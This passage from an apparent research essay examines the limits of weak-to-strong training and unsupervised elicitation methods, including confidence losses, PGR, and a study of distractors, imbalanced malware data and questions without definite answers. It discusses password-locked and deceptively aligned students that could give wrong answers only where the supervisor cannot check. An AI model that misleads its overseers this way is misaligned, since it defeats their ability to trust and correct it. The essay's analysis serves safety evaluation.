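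Burns and colleagues tested the confidence loss only on students without a planted objective, so this remains a prediction. One of their results supports it, showing that the method helps little when the student has learned a rule other than the intended one. When every prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, which made copying it the easiest thing to learn, the confidence loss reached an average PGR of only about 0.05, compared with around 0.8 on the original tasks.

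Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same password-locked model on weak labels, with and without the confidence loss, and comparing how much of the hidden ability each copy recovers. The loss might preserve the lock, because the locked student favors poor answers from the start.

The reported gains also have limits unrelated to conflicting objectives. The loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students and reduced performance on some datasets. It also requires knowing roughly how common each answer is. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded to 1, which suits datasets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. If only 1% of the computer commands in a dataset were malicious, the same rule would label half of them malicious. The paper recommends estimating the proportion from the weak labels,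 but a supervisor that can't recognize malicious commands would give a poor estimate.

### Datasets that make the problem easier

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined three convenient features of the usual test data. The answers are balanced, the data rarely contain anything more noticeable to the model than the truth, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. The researchers built datasets without these features and tested two alternatives to weak supervision on them.

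Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels from outside the model. In some of these methods, the model labels a few examples, those labels go into its next prompt, and the process repeats. Others use the model's internal activity. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), for example, finds a direction in that activity that gives confident, opposite values to a statement and its negation. Easy-to-hard generalization, the other alternative, trains a model on correct labels for simple questions in the hope that it will also answer difficult ones correctly. Here the simple questions were about which of two numbers is larger. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

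As a distraction, the researchers took pairs of solutions to school math problems, one correct and one incorrect, and wrote that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. On political statements, the methods could pick up either factual accuracy or political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method's answers still matched political leaning better than factual accuracy.

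The unbalanced data consisted of sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malware. The researchers scored each method by how often it rated a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard one, which doesn't use those examples. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. But imbalance was not always harmful. On math, CCS did at least as well when all its training solutions were wrong as when half were right, though it did much worse when all were right.

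To test questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions. A good method would produce confident judgments about the math and uncertain ones about the opinions. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but all of them produced nearly as confident judgments about the opinions. The researchers acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic and that some methods simply learned to distinguish the two kinds of text.

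They also combined methods, hoping that the unsupervised part would find what the model represents most clearly and the easy questions would rule out the wrong candidates. Some versions combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes. These combinations sometimes helped. On the political statements, for example, only combined probes tracked factual accuracy when that was the goal. But none worked reliably across all the datasets.

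The study did not test weak-to-strong training, so these results don't apply to it directly. Canavan and colleagues note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the techniques they tested, but weak labels also provide information that unsupervised methods lack. The professor's opinion was right only half the time. Weak labels that are right 70% of the time would therefore match the truth more often than they matched his opinion, as long as his opinion didn't also influence the supervisor.

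Weak labels lose this advantage when the competing pattern gives wrong answers only on questions the supervisor can't answer. Suppose the supervisor is always right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and guesses on the other 200. A student that always gives the right answer will match about 900 of the labels, and so will a student that is right on the 800 and wrong on the 200. Since both fit the labels equally well, which one training produces will depend on what the model learned before or alongside its weak training.

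Even cooperative students don't always extend what they learn to harder cases. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on the test as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. As with the second target, this could not be seen from the average score.

### What the results can be used for

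The original experiments test whether a strong model uses what it knows when it is trained on poor labels. Burns and colleagues list the absence of deceptive alignment as an assumption, so it would be unfair to fault the experiments for not covering it. They also describe their methods as proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them. In their plan, weak-to-strong training helps to align a model, and developers then check the result separately by trying to provoke bad behavior and by examining the model's internal workings.

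Studying students without conflicting objectives is also scientifically useful. As the preference-trained students in the main experiment showed, a method has to work on a cooperative student before its failure on another kind of student is very informative.

Burns and colleagues describe other ways their setup may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they might copy human mistakes more readily than today's students copy a small model's. The students' pretraining data also included human writing much like the test questions, whereas superhuman knowledge might never appear in writing. To check how much this second problem matters, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise vision models that had learned from images without labels. The students still recovered about half the gap, so earlier exposure to the answers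 isn't essential.

A very high PGR also provides some protection against selective errors, at least on the test itself. The student's accuracy falls short of the strong ceiling's by

$$(1 - \text{PGR}) \times (\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor})$$

With a 20-point gap and a PGR of 0.5, the student falls 10 points short of the ceiling, or 100 questions in every 1,000, and all of them could be in the supervisor's blind spot. With a PGR of 0.97, the shortfall is only 6 questions in every 1,000. The number of lost answers can be somewhat higher than the shortfall, because the student may be right on some questions that the ceiling gets wrong, but the higher PGR still leaves much less room for a large hidden failure.

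Nobody can calculate PGR where it would matter most, because it requires correct answers and weak supervision is meant for questions on which people don't have them. A developer would have to infer from good scores on checkable questions that the student can also be trusted on the rest. That inference is reasonable if the student treats both kinds of question alike, but a student with a conflicting objective may not. Burns and colleagues list estimating the student's errors without labels as an open problem. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were catastrophic, and their example is detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss.

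Burns and colleagues hope to learn from a superhuman model whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true and whether code contains a backdoor. A model with aims of its own would have the most reason to mislead its supervisor on these questions. If a developer cites results from cooperative students as evidence that such a model's answers are reliable, that conclusion rests mostly on the unstated assumption that the model is cooperative too.

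The assumption also covers only base models, not student models already trained as assistants, such as those used by Osooli and colleagues and those trained with PACT. Developers who want to rely on the original results therefore have a reason to apply weak supervision as early as possible, and they would still need to check that later training did not introduce a conflicting aim.

Failures with cooperative students are more informative about this problem than successes. If a student with no conflicting objective recovers only a tenth of the gap, as in the original reward-modeling experiments, there is little reason to expect more from a student that has one. A success has to be tested again with a student that has a conflicting objective. The most useful test would take a method that works well, plant a conflict in the student, and calculate PGR separately for the questions that the supervisor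 can and can't judge.
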